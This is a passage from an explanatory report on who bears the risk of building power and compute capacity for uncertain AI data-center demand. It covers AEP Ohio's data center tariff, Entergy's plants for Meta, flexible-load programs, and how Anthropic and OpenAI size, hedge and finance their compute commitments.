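8. **Did the planner spend the effort on the right uncertainty?** For the western American grid, Hobbs found that considering several futures improved the plan far more than modeling the network, the hours of the year or power plant operations in finer detail. An hour-by-hour simulation of a single demand forecast can look rigorous and still miss the main risk.

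9. **Whose losses does the plan count?** A utility that earns a profit on construction has a reason to put a high cost on shortages. The regulator should ask for the result at half that cost and see whether the plan changes.

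## Using tariffs, contracts and flexible service to share the risk

If a utility builds capacity and the expected customers don't come, the terms on which data centers get power largely determine who pays for it. A large-load tariff, which sets prices and conditions for very large customers, can require a data center to pay for most of the capacity built for it, even if it never uses that capacity. Some utilities will also connect a customer sooner if it agrees to cut its use when the grid is short of power, or if it brings its own power plant.

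### How an idle line reaches other people's bills

State regulators usually approve a total sum that a utility may collect each year, then divide it among groups of customers. Xie and colleagues write the total as:

yearly revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base) + taxes

A utility's rate base is the money it has invested and not yet recovered. A line built for one campus normally enters the rate base whether or not the campus uses it. Regulators divide the cost of lines and plants largely by each customer group's share of peak demand. If the campus draws half of what it planned, its share of the cost shrinks and other customers pay more, because the total cost stays the same.

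The largest data centers connect directly to high-voltage lines and don't use neighborhood wires, so the disputed costs are mainly for transmission and, where the utility owns them, power plants. Other customers' rates can fall when a data center uses existing spare capacity, because it helps pay for equipment they would otherwise have paid for alone.

### The terms of AEP Ohio's tariff

The utility AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centers around Columbus in March 2023 because it lacked the transmission lines to serve them. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) told it to lift the moratorium and adopt a data center tariff. The commission chose a settlement backed by AEP Ohio, the commission's own staff and the state's consumer advocate over one from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and a manufacturers' group (PUCO, 2025). The commission wanted to protect other customers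 from the cost of underused lines.

The tariff applies to new data centers of 25 MW or more. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets out these terms:

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Study fee | $10,000 to $100,000, depending on size, and the developer must control the site |
| Construction costs | The customer repays all of them if it cancels, or delays by more than 12 months, before service starts |
| Ramp schedule | Up to four years, at no less than 50, 65, 80 and 90 percent of full capacity |
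| Contract length | The ramp period plus eight years |
| Minimum bill | Up to 85 percent of contracted capacity, used or not |
| Collateral | Half of all minimum charges over the contract, unless the customer has strong credit and a lot of cash |
| Exit fee | Three years of minimum charges, available from five years after the ramp |

For a 1 GW campus, the study fee comes to only 10 cents per kilowatt, while the Kentucky utilities paid about $39 per kilowatt to reserve a turbine. The fee's main use is to make developers name a site, and the expensive terms begin when the customer signs.

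The minimum bill rises with size, from 60 percent of capacity at 25 MW to a maximum of 85 percent at about 117 MW. The previous tariff's minimum was 65 percent, according to the law firm Vorys.

A customer that needs less capacity than it contracted for can transfer up to a quarter of it to another data center, provided the recipient accepts the same terms. Both must attest that no money changed hands beyond the cost of the transfer, so a developer can't reserve capacity cheaply and resell it.

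### A worked bill

Suppose the example utility builds 1 GW for one campus, at its usual cost of $0.25 billion a year, and sets its rates to recover exactly that cost if the campus uses the full 1 GW. The campus turns out to need 500 MW. AEP Ohio's tariff mainly covers transmission, so its real charges would be lower, but the percentages work the same way.

| Minimum bill | The campus pays, $ million a year | Other customers pay, $ million a year |
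|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 125 |
| 65% | 162.5 | 87.5 |
| 85% | 212.5 | 37.5 |

Over a twelve-year contract with a four-year ramp, the campus owes at least $2.3 billion. The capacity costs $3.0 billion over the same period, so other customers could have to cover a shortfall of about $0.7 billion. More than half of the shortfall arises during the ramp, when the minimum bill applies to a smaller contracted capacity but the whole gigawatt is already available. The utility could reduce the shortfall by building in stages that match the ramp.

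The exit fee gives no discount. A customer can leave no earlier than three years before the contract ends, and the fee is three years of minimum charges, or $638 million, the same amount the customer would have owed by staying.

If the company goes bankrupt, the utility has the collateral, here $1.15 billion. That covers half of what the campus owes on the first day. If the utility holds the full sum throughout, then by the end of the seventh year the collateral covers everything still owed. But a customer with a credit rating of at least A- and enough cash, here more than $11.5 billion, posts no collateral, even though its rating could fall a long way in twelve years.

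Contract length is a bigger weakness. If the equipment lasts 40 years at the same yearly cost, the total is $10 billion and the customer has committed to 23 percent of it. Recovering the rest depends on the campus staying or on someone else needing the capacity.

A minimum bill also changes who pays for idle capacity without making it less wasteful. With an 85 percent minimum, an entirely idle gigawatt costs other customers about $40 million a year instead of $250 million while the contract lasts. A regulator who looked only at household bills during those years would approve almost any plant that a data center signed for.

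### What changed in Ohio and Indiana

Before the tariff, 50 customers had requested 30 GW from AEP Ohio, according to Tomich (2026) in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. That was nearly three times the utility's record peak. Developers of about 13 GW paid for a study, and developers of 5.6 GW signed contracts, Evans reports in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working, critics aren't*. The utility had already contracted for another 12.2 GW, and it expects to connect the full 17.8 GW by 2035.

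The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members buy a lot of electricity, disputes that this shows the tariff working. Its president said AEP had used the 30 GW figure with the media and never for planning. AEP's *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025), a request to PJM, supports that claim. It counted only the 13 GW with paid studies and reduced that to 11.1 GW because the tariff's minimum bill is 85 percent.

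But 11.1 GW was far too high. Customers later signed for 5.6 GW, and applying the same 85 percent to that gives 4.8 GW. The 85 percent is also the wrong discount, because it measures what customers must pay for, not what they will use. Data centers in Texas reached about half of the load they requested, and at that rate the signed Ohio projects would use 2.8 GW. The manufacturers argued in February 2026 that AEP's forecast was still at least 3.3 GW too high, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. A minimum bill does not stop an inflated forecast from raising PJM's auction prices.

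The new tariff has the strictest terms, but it doesn't currently apply to the 12.2 GW signed earlier, which is more than two-thirds of the contracted total. AEP Ohio says this could change in a pending rate case.

Indiana Michigan Power, a sister company of AEP Ohio, adopted similar terms for customers of 70 MW or more. These customers must sign contracts for at least 12 years, pay for at least 80 percent of their capacity and get the state commission's approval to reduce it. After the change, the forecast of Indiana Michigan Power's new load in 2030 fell by about half, to 3.2 GW, according to RMI. AEP Ohio's forecast for the same year fell by about a third, to 7.6 GW.

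RMI credits the tariffs for both declines. The tariff can only partly explain Ohio's decline, because AEP expected the projects in its study queue to start drawing power in 2031. The 2030 forecast probably fell mostly because AEP now counts only projects with signed agreements. The tariff gives those signatures more weight, but a utility could adopt the counting rule without it.

Indiana also has early evidence that other customers can benefit. Indiana Michigan Power has proposed cutting its rates by about $59 million in 2027, which it attributes partly to revenue from data centers and other large customers, according to T&D World's *Indiana Michigan Power proposes $59 million base rate reduction for 2027*. The risk to other customers comes later, if growth stops after the utility has built for it.

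### Whether the speculation moved

Projects that leave one utility's list may have been duplicates, in which case every forecast improves, or they may have moved to a utility with less demanding terms.

AEP's contracts in other states rose quickly after the Ohio tariff took effect. Between October 2025 and February 2026, its total contracted load doubled to 56 GW, and its contracted load in Texas rose from 13 GW to about 36 GW, according to T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* (2026). The timing is consistent with developers moving from Ohio to Texas, but the totals can't confirm this because they don't identify the developers and they count signed contracts, while most of what Ohio lost was unsigned requests.

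*Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (Prabhakar, 2026), a brief for the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Ohio, argues that the tariff drives away real customers. It applies the Ramsey rule, under which a utility should recover its fixed costs mainly from the customers least likely to react to the price. Data centers can move more easily than households, and if they leave, households pay for the whole grid.

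The rule minimizes lost sales, but it doesn't account for who caused the cost, and data centers are less sensitive to these charges than the argument assumes. Prabhakar treats Indiana's minimum, which is five points lower than Ohio's, as an advantage. On the example's 1 GW campus, that difference is worth $12.5 million a year, while the computing hardware costs about $30 billion. A company with that much to spend would be unlikely to choose a state for this reason. But a developer with no tenant and no financing can't post $1.15 billion of collateral, and has a strong reason to look for a utility that doesn't require it.

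The tariff therefore probably moved some of the weakest projects elsewhere and removed many duplicates, without deterring the strongest. More utilities are adopting such terms, according to *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026), so weak projects have fewer places to go.

The tariff hasn't kept very large projects away either. By October 2026, AEP's contracted load had reached 84 GW, and most of the latest increase came from one 10.4 GW data center in Ohio, according to Utility Dive's *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (2026). The data center, probably the Piketon campus that President Trump announced in April, is about as large as AEP Ohio's record peak and nearly twice the total load the utility signed in the first round. When one contract covers that much load, its collateral and bankruptcy terms matter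 more than its minimum-bill percentage.

### Entergy's plants for Meta

Entergy Louisiana negotiated its terms with a single customer, Meta. In August 2025, regulators approved three gas plants for Meta's Hyperion campus, with safeguards that include a minimum bill. S&P Global reports that a group of large industrial customers, including Dow and ExxonMobil, objected that the campus would raise Entergy's electricity needs in the state by roughly 30 percent. Entergy has since proposed seven more plants totaling over 5,200 MW, which it describes as "paid for by Meta".

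In *Supporting strong protections for customers as state sets clear path*, Phillip May, who heads Entergy Louisiana, makes the narrower claim that Meta is funding 7.5 GW of gas plants "through its contract term". The promise therefore depends on which costs the contract assigns to Meta and when the contract ends.

In December 2026, Meta agreed to pay another $331 million under a proposed settlement, including $238 million toward Entergy's Westlake plant (Mckendry, 2026, *Meta agrees to cover $331 million in power costs under Entergy deal*). The settlement would reduce what Entergy's other customers pay.

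It is also hard to say which plants Entergy is adding because of Meta. Entergy wants to buy Cottonwood, an existing gas plant in Texas, for $1.8 billion. May says the company planned the purchase before Meta was a potential customer, to replace units that are more than fifty years old. Investors and others pressed the company over the cost, and one analyst called the deal "increasingly in doubt" (Walton, 2026, *Under pressure, Entergy looks to mitigate cost of $1.8B Texas gas plant*). A utility that is both growing and replacing old plants can justify almost any purchase on either ground.

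Construction costs are a further risk. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* that one of the first plants is already over its original budget. Meta bears the overrun if its payments are based on the actual cost, but other customers bear it if the payments are based on the estimate.

Louisiana commissioner Davante Lewis, who voted against the first three plants, asked what customers will pay if Meta doesn't renew after 20 years, WBRZ reports. At the $2,194 per kilowatt that PPL expects to pay at Mill Creek, 5,200 MW would cost roughly $11.4 billion. If Entergy recovers that cost evenly, $3.8 billion would remain unrecovered after 20 years on a 30-year schedule, and $5.7 billion on a 40-year schedule. Nothing would remain if the contract makes Meta pay off the plants within its term, so the depreciation schedule is one of the most important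 details of the deal.

If Louisiana needed the leftover plants, they would be cheaper than new ones, because two-thirds of their cost would already be paid. But if 2.26 GW of plants corresponds to a 30 percent increase in Entergy's needs, 7.5 GW is roughly what all its other customers in the state use. Ordinary growth couldn't absorb that much for decades.

The commission plans to vote on the seven plants on December 16, 2026. Opponents have asked a judge to stop the vote, saying the commission adopted its fast-track procedure without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*). *Meta hides data center info* (Arbaje, 2026) argues that secrecy is also shifting risk to other customers. Outsiders can't check the minimum bill, the depreciation or the treatment of overruns without reading the contract.

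### Faster connection in return for cutting use

A data center that uses less electricity in the few hours a year when demand is highest can connect without new power plants, as long as the local lines can carry its load the rest of the time.

*Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 study by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimated that the existing American grid could take 76 GW of new load if the new customers gave up 0.25 percent of the electricity they could use in a year, and 126 GW if they gave up 1 percent. BloombergNEF expects data center capacity to grow by about 71 GW between the end of 2025 and 2030, so 76 GW would in theory cover all of it. But the study left out transmission limits, which often determine whether a particular site can connect.

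A simulation that includes a network shows a smaller gain in load but much faster access to power. Xie and colleagues describe a test on an artificial Texas grid with 2,000 connection points, where planners screened sites in advance and customers agreed to pause or shift their work. The grid could host 9 to 21 percent more load, and customers got their first power in 12 to 18 months instead of 5 to 8 years.

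An AI company gains far more by connecting to the grid sooner than it loses by accepting occasional power cuts. If a 1 GW campus has to earn roughly $9 billion a year to recover its equipment cost, losing 1 percent of its electricity would cost it about $90 million a year. Connecting a year earlier would be worth a hundred years of such cuts, ignoring interest.

Indiana Michigan Power also offers customers a credit of $8.50 a month for each kilowatt they agree to cut on request, according to the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Utility Articles 4.2.26* (2026). That is $102,000 a year per megawatt, enough to make up for about 100 hours of lost computing. The utility now bases the credit on PJM's four latest auctions instead of a ten-year average, so it will fall if capacity prices do. Google has a contract to cut its power use on request and also transfer generating capacity to the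 utility.

Programs differ in what customers get in return for power cuts. Schwartz and Stenclik (2026), in *Resource Adequacy with Large Loads*, contrast the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, with Texas. The Southwest Power Pool connects customers sooner if they accept power cuts in emergencies, while Texas's Senate Bill 6 imposes cuts on large loads without offering faster connection.

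Engineers have shown that AI computing can slow down on request. In a 2025 test in Phoenix, the startup Emerald AI reduced the power draw of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25 percent for three hours while protecting the most urgent work. But the cluster would have drawn well under 1 MW, and a winter storm can last for days, much longer than the test.

Operators may also be unwilling to cut their power use when asked. At $9 billion a year per gigawatt, each megawatt-hour of computing has to earn about $1,000, so an operator may prefer to pay a smaller penalty than comply. A company can pause the training of a new model, but people using a chatbot expect an immediate answer. Schwartz and Stenclik note that the utility often can't see which kind of work a site is doing. A utility that relies on cuts should therefore have a switch that it controls, and test it.

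The cuts also become harder as more customers rely on them. In the Duke estimates, increasing the added load by two-thirds, from 76 GW to 126 GW, quadruples the rate of cuts because the shortage spreads from a few extreme hours to many ordinary ones. Schwartz and Stenclik suggest crediting flexible load like a power plant, based on how long and how often it can respond. They also warn that badly designed programs can discourage investors from building plants that the grid will need later.

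For the example utility, a flexible connection is most useful as a temporary arrangement. If the capacity the utility holds options on is late, customers who accept cuts in supply until it arrives would make the delay much cheaper.

### Power plants on the data center's own site

Power from a data center's own generators costs more than power from a large plant. Prabhakar cites 2024 estimates of $39 to $56 per megawatt-hour for a large, efficient gas plant and $67 to $112 for a smaller on-site turbine. For a 1 GW campus with an 85 percent load factor, the difference is roughly $0.2 to $0.4 billion a year. Over 20 years, that adds up to $4 to $8 billion, which is less than the revenue the campus needs in one year.

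Prabhakar says that an on-site turbine can start up in 12 to 18 months, compared with four to five years for a grid connection. Only a developer who already has a turbine, or can get a small one quickly, could start up that soon.

On-site power spares a utility from building for a customer who may not stay. But a campus that disconnects completely pays nothing toward lines the utility has already built, and it needs its own spare generators because it can't share anyone else's. Prabhakar blames the tariff for pushing data centers toward this choice, but the value of starting early is a bigger reason, since it is many times the cost of a minimum bill.

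A campus that generates its own power and keeps a grid connection as backup can be hard for a utility to plan for. It buys little electricity, but if its turbines fail on a hot afternoon, the utility suddenly has to serve the full load. AEP Ohio requires these campuses to have equipment that instantly cuts their load by at least as much as their generators were supplying. A utility could instead charge for the backup capacity.

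Grid operators have begun to offer faster connections to customers with on-site or contracted generation. The Southwest Power Pool has such a program, and PJM proposed one in January 2026. Schwartz and Stenclik caution that plants bought for individual campuses may not be what the wider system needs. They suggest that planners include these plants in the regional plan from the start.

### The utility's own share of the risk

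None of these arrangements puts much of the risk on the utility. Under the revenue formula, a utility earns a return on whatever is in its rate base. At an allowed return of 7 percent, it earns about $70 million in the first year on each $1 billion of new equipment. Part of that pays interest on debt, and the rest is profit. A minimum bill protects this income as well as households.

AEP's five-year investment plan grew from $72 billion in October 2025 to $78 billion the following spring and $100 billion in October 2026. Signed contracts may justify all of this spending, but AEP forecasts the load, writes the tariff and builds the equipment, and it profits when all three are large. Martucci reports that this profit model is complicating efforts to screen out speculative projects.

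Under Ohio's settlement, AEP Ohio can't simply keep exit fees or seized collateral. It must record them as money owed, with interest, and propose to the commission what to do with them, Power Magazine reports. The utility therefore gains nothing extra when a data center fails, but it still earns its return on the line.

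## How AI companies decide how much compute to buy

AI companies are the buyers in many of these contracts. Some own their data centers. Others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of their computing from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Even when renting, a company that wants capacity in two years usually has to commit now to paying for it.

### Ordering before the revenue arrives

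In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a company chooses its 2027 capacity before it knows its 2027 revenue, because a data center takes a year or two to build or reserve (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years and was running at about $10 billion a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027.

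Amodei could have ordered $1 trillion a year of compute to match, a commitment of $5 trillion over five years. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". The company would owe $200 billion a year more than its revenue, before paying any staff. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so filling the gap would take about two and a half such offerings a year.

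A 20 percent miss is also small at this rate of growth. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion at the end of 2027, a quarter of the plan. Amodei was confident that AI as able as a "country of geniuses" would arrive within a few years. He was much less sure how soon customers would pay for it, and thought trillions in revenue might follow one to five years later.

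Patel objected that anyone who believed this should buy as much compute as possible, since even a few years of such AI would be worth trillions of dollars. Amodei answered that the industry was doing roughly that. He estimated its construction at 10 to 15 GW in 2026, tripling each year, with each gigawatt costing $10 billion to $15 billion a year. He was cautious about how much of that compute one company could safely promise to pay for.

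### How possible ruin changes the order

Under the newsvendor rule, which weighs the cost of a shortage against the cost of excess, AI companies should buy a lot of compute because they earn high margins. Suppose $1 billion of compute brings in $3 billion of revenue if customers want it. Buying $1 billion too little loses $2 billion of profit and buying $1 billion too much wastes $1 billion, so the company should aim for a two-thirds chance of having enough.

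Now suppose customers will need $20 billion, $60 billion or $100 billion of compute next year, with probabilities of 30, 30 and 40 percent. The company has $20 billion in cash and no one will lend it more.

| Compute bought, $ billion | Profit if customers need 20 | Profit if they need 60 | Profit if they need 100 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 0 | 120 | 120 | 84 |
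| 80 | −20 | 100 | 160 | 88 |
| 100 | −40 | 80 | 200 | 92 |

Under the newsvendor rule, the company would buy $100 billion of compute, the order with the highest average profit. But that order carries a 30 percent chance of losing $40 billion, which is twice the company's cash and would put it out of business. With an $80 billion order, the most it could lose is its $20 billion in cash. The smaller order lowers average profit by $4 billion but removes the risk of failure, so it is the better choice if the company's later years are worth more than about $13 billion.

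The largest order a company can survive is therefore:

revenue in the worst case it wants to survive + cash + what it could still borrow − its other costs

An AI company should buy the smaller of this limit and the newsvendor amount. Every extra dollar of cash increases the limit by a dollar, which is one reason AI companies raise money long before they need it.

Amodei described a similar test at a conference in December 2025, where he said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to exceed about nine times in ten, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic can still buy more compute than that scenario requires. In the example, an $80 billion order passes the test and still covers demand of $60 billion. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had bought enough for quite strong growth,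 but not for another year of full tenfold growth.

### A model that includes research

The example leaves out research, which uses the same chips. Amodei gave Patel a simplified model of an AI company that also does research. The company pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half to serve customers, which brings in $150 billion. It uses the other half to develop new models. Its profit is $50 billion, ignoring staff and other costs.

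The company fixes the $100 billion in advance, and demand then determines how much is left for research. The table shows what happens if demand is half or double the forecast.

| Demand | Compute for customers, $ billion | Compute for research, $ billion | Revenue, $ billion | Profit, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the forecast | 25 | 75 | 75 | −25 |
| As forecast | 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 |
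| Double, serving everyone | 100 | 0 | 300 | 200 |
| Double, keeping research at half | 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 |

A company that buys too little compute is very profitable but has none left for research, while one that buys too much loses money but has plenty for research. Amodei concludes that a profitable year may only mean that a company underestimated demand. The most profitable case also can't last, since a company that stops developing models soon has nothing competitive to sell.

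A company that buys too much compute can use the excess for research, but the added research capacity is worth less than it costs. Raising the share of compute used for research from 50 to 70 percent would allow a model only 1.4 times as large, and Amodei expects each further increase to bring smaller gains.

The company in the model can also survive a larger revenue shortfall than the one in the bankruptcy example. It spends two-thirds of its expected revenue on compute, so it breaks even if revenue falls a third short. At that ratio, a company that expected $1 trillion would buy $667 billion of compute and still make money if revenue were $800 billion. The company in the bankruptcy example fails because it ordered as much compute as its most optimistic revenue forecast would cover.

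### Anthropic's forecast miss in 2026

Anthropic's first large error was instead to underestimate demand. It had planned for tenfold annual growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*. At that rate, usage roughly triples in three months, compared with an increase of about 78 percent at the planned rate. If compute needs grew in step with usage, Anthropic needed about two-thirds more compute by the end of March than it had planned for.

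Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists three options for a company short of compute: limit usage, delay new customers, or buy scarcer and perhaps more expensive compute elsewhere. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained of stricter limits, and some said they were cancelling, though software bugs had also made the product worse. In May, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center that Elon Musk's xAI built for its own models and SpaceX now owns. The deal gave Anthropic 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 MW of capacity within a month, and Anthropic doubled some of Claude Code's limits.

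In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which it says cost "significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The table shows the company's results for the year so far. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

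| 2026 | Revenue, $ billion | Operating result, $ billion | Compute cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | −1.7 | |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | +1.0 | 48 cents |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | −0.6 | 58 cents |

The second quarter resembles the model's case of unexpected demand, in which a company short of compute makes a profit. In the third quarter, compute cost about $1.7 billion more than it would have at the second quarter's 48 cents. The short-term contracts did not cause the whole loss. Anthropic also recorded a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations and would have made a profit without it.

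Meanwhile, Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed to 47 percent in the third quarter, an annual rate of about 4.6-fold. Within nine months, its growth had been both far above and well below the tenfold annual rate it had planned for. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes much of the slowdown to customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's models and strong competition from OpenAI, rather than to a lack of compute.

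### OpenAI and the cloud companies

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The same month, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American data centers. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center. He also told Patel that some other companies seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet".

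The argument for OpenAI's approach is that ordering early secures sites, power and chips at long-term prices and means a company doesn't have to turn customers away. Anthropic's experience in the spring of 2026 supports this. The drawback is the cost of waiting for demand to catch up. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI's 2025 accounts, made public by the journalist Ed Zitron, show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of the spending went to Microsoft. Much of the capacity OpenAI has ordered isn't due until later, so one year's loss can't settle whether the plan is sound. But the plan works only if investors keep covering the losses.

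OpenAI has also filed for a stock market listing, now expected in 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Its current commitments are not yet in any public filing, so its position is much harder to check than Anthropic's.

The big cloud companies can use income from their other businesses to cover losses if they misjudge demand. They account for most of the $715 billion of capital spending that the IEA counts for 2026, and they too now need outside money. Google planned to raise $80 billion for its expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). A cloud company can use spare chips for its own products or rent them to someone else, and it has customers under contract. Anthropic alone must pay three of them at least about $276 billion, even if it never uses the capacity. It owes Google $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, as Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's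 IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. But customers pay only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity, so the cloud companies must build first and risk that a customer can't pay.

Anthropic no longer looks like the cautious buyer. The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) estimates from Anthropic's deals that the company's capacity will grow from 2 GW at the start of 2026 to over 30 GW by the end of the decade. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments totaled $900.9 billion by November. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year starting October 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with the rest due by 2045.

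Whether Anthropic can afford this depends on its cash as well as its growth. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion on hand before its stock market listing, which raised as much as $81 billion more. If revenue stayed at the third quarter's rate of $68 billion a year, the company could meet its commitments until about spring 2030. If revenue immediately fell by half, its money would last until early 2029. Both estimates assume that payments are spread evenly after the first year and that costs other than compute stay at about $23 billion a year. They leave out new borrowing and any commitments Anthropic could escape. They support Amodei's claim that things would have to go "pretty badly" for Anthropic to be in financial trouble, at least for the next two years.

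### What the hedges cost

Anthropic's commitments to buy compute are firmer than its customers' commitments to buy from Anthropic. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, many of which can cut back or leave with little notice. Anthropic has begun offering lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. In June it had $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, less than a sixth of its compute bill for the following year.

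Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and spent years writing software that assigns each job to whichever chips suit it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Using several suppliers limits the damage if one fails or raises prices, but it doesn't protect Anthropic from weak demand, because Anthropic owes each supplier a minimum. Several of these suppliers also compete with Anthropic and could put their own needs first.

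Anthropic's contracts run from one year to twenty, so it can let the short ones expire if demand falls, though short-term compute has a higher price. Its agreements with SpaceX could be worth $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can end them on 90 days' notice. The price in May was $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), it has since risen to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and neither side can now give notice before January 2027 for the first agreement or March for the second. Anthropic could therefore leave both agreements after paying less than $19 billion, counting from the start of December.

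SpaceX can also leave the contract, and Musk says SpaceX asked for the short term. If it took the chips back during a boom, Anthropic would lose capacity when replacements were scarcest. Before the contract more than doubled in size, the financial data firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

Some of Anthropic's other commitments may never take effect. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about $213.8 billion of them either depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing or a site, or include a right to terminate. For example, $34.9 billion of its commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure its lease. These conditions help Anthropic in a general slump, when lenders pull back and it needs less compute, but hurt it if credit dries up while customers still want more.

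Anthropic reserves data center space early and waits to order chips until it knows better what it needs, under a program called Anthropic Direct. This applies the staged construction described earlier to leases. For Anthropic's first sites, developers borrowed about $10.6 billion per gigawatt for the buildings, while lenders committed $34.5 billion for the chips in slightly more than 1 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Going by debt alone, a company that reserves only the building has committed about a quarter of the money. It still has to pay rent on an empty building if it never orders the chips, and the chips may have sold out by the time it tries to order them.

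A right to resell unused compute works well when one company has misjudged demand and others haven't. For example, SpaceX had more capacity at Colossus than it was using, and Anthropic had too little. In the earlier example, a company that orders $100 billion of compute has $80 billion unused if customers need only $20 billion. Reselling that for 60 percent of what it paid would turn a $40 billion loss into an $8 billion profit. If every AI company were selling at once and the price fell to 10 percent, the company would still lose $32 billion and fail. A supplier that can't choose its final customer will also want a higher price or the right to reject buyers.

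**Switching chips between customers and research** is the easiest hedge, because a company can reassign many of them within days. Anthropic has plenty to reassign, since research clearly took more than half of its computing spending in the first half of 2026. According to Kahn, it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and $2.4 billion on computing for customers. The research figure probably includes other research costs, because the two add up to more than the company's quarterly results leave room for. Switching lets a company serve a surge in demand but delays its next model. In a slump, it puts idle chips to use but doesn't reduce the bill.

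### Aging chips and borrowed money

A utility can keep a spare power line until demand grows enough to use it, but AI chips lose value while they sit idle because newer ones do the same work more cheaply. This is why Amodei worries so much about being off by a single year. Suppose a set of chips could earn $100 million in its first year, then 30 percent less each year than the year before, for a total of $277 million over five years. If customers arrive a year late, the company loses 36 percent of that total, and if they arrive two years late, it loses 61 percent.

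Chips lose value more slowly with age when compute is scarce. For example, Colossus 1 opened in 2024, and SpaceX could still rent out all of it in 2026. The loss is worse in a slump, because newer chips and weaker demand both reduce the value of old chips.

Accounting can hide the loss for a while. A company that buys chips spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them, recording a yearly charge called depreciation. On $34.5 billion of chips, the charge is $6.9 billion a year over five years or $11.5 billion a year over three. The cash spent is the same, but the longer schedule makes early profits look larger. If the chips turn out to be worthless after three years, a company using the five-year schedule has to write off the remaining $13.8 billion at once, probably in a year when its revenue is also falling.

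Borrowing makes a wrong guess about demand more expensive because the payments continue. In Anthropic's $34.5 billion chip financing, which Epoch AI describes, a company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip maker Broadcom, which profits from selling the systems, can take over the lease or have the equipment sold, and it covers most of the lenders' remaining shortfall. Lenders charged 5.75 percent interest on $24 billion that Broadcom supports and 8.5 percent on $4.5 billion that it doesn't, though part of the difference is because the $24 billion is also repaid first.

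At 5.75 percent, repaying $34.5 billion in equal installments over five years would cost about $8.1 billion a year. After two years, the borrower would still owe about $21.8 billion. If the chips lost value as in the example above, they would be worth about $13.4 billion by then. A default at that point would leave a shortfall of about $8.5 billion, and Broadcom would have to cover most of it.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing, partly because investors lent so much when Anthropic was far smaller. Forkast puts Anthropic's off-balance-sheet chip debt at $71 billion, which seems to include a second, preliminary deal of $36 billion. Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost closed to companies that depend on AI data centers for revenue. Musk has an interest in saying so because SpaceX competes with the small cloud companies that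 rely most on such loans.

The debt on the buildings lasts longer than the debt on the chips. Five data centers for Anthropic have $15.2 billion of loans. At one of them, Lake Mariner, the cloud company Fluidstack has leased the space for ten years, twice the length of Anthropic's chip lease. The loan's interest rate is 7.75 percent even though Google has agreed to cover missed rent. Google is also one of Anthropic's shareholders and its largest cloud supplier by minimum payments. If Anthropic failed, Google could lose on its guarantees, its shares and its $121.3 billion contract at the same time.

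## How chip, memory and turbine makers size their factories

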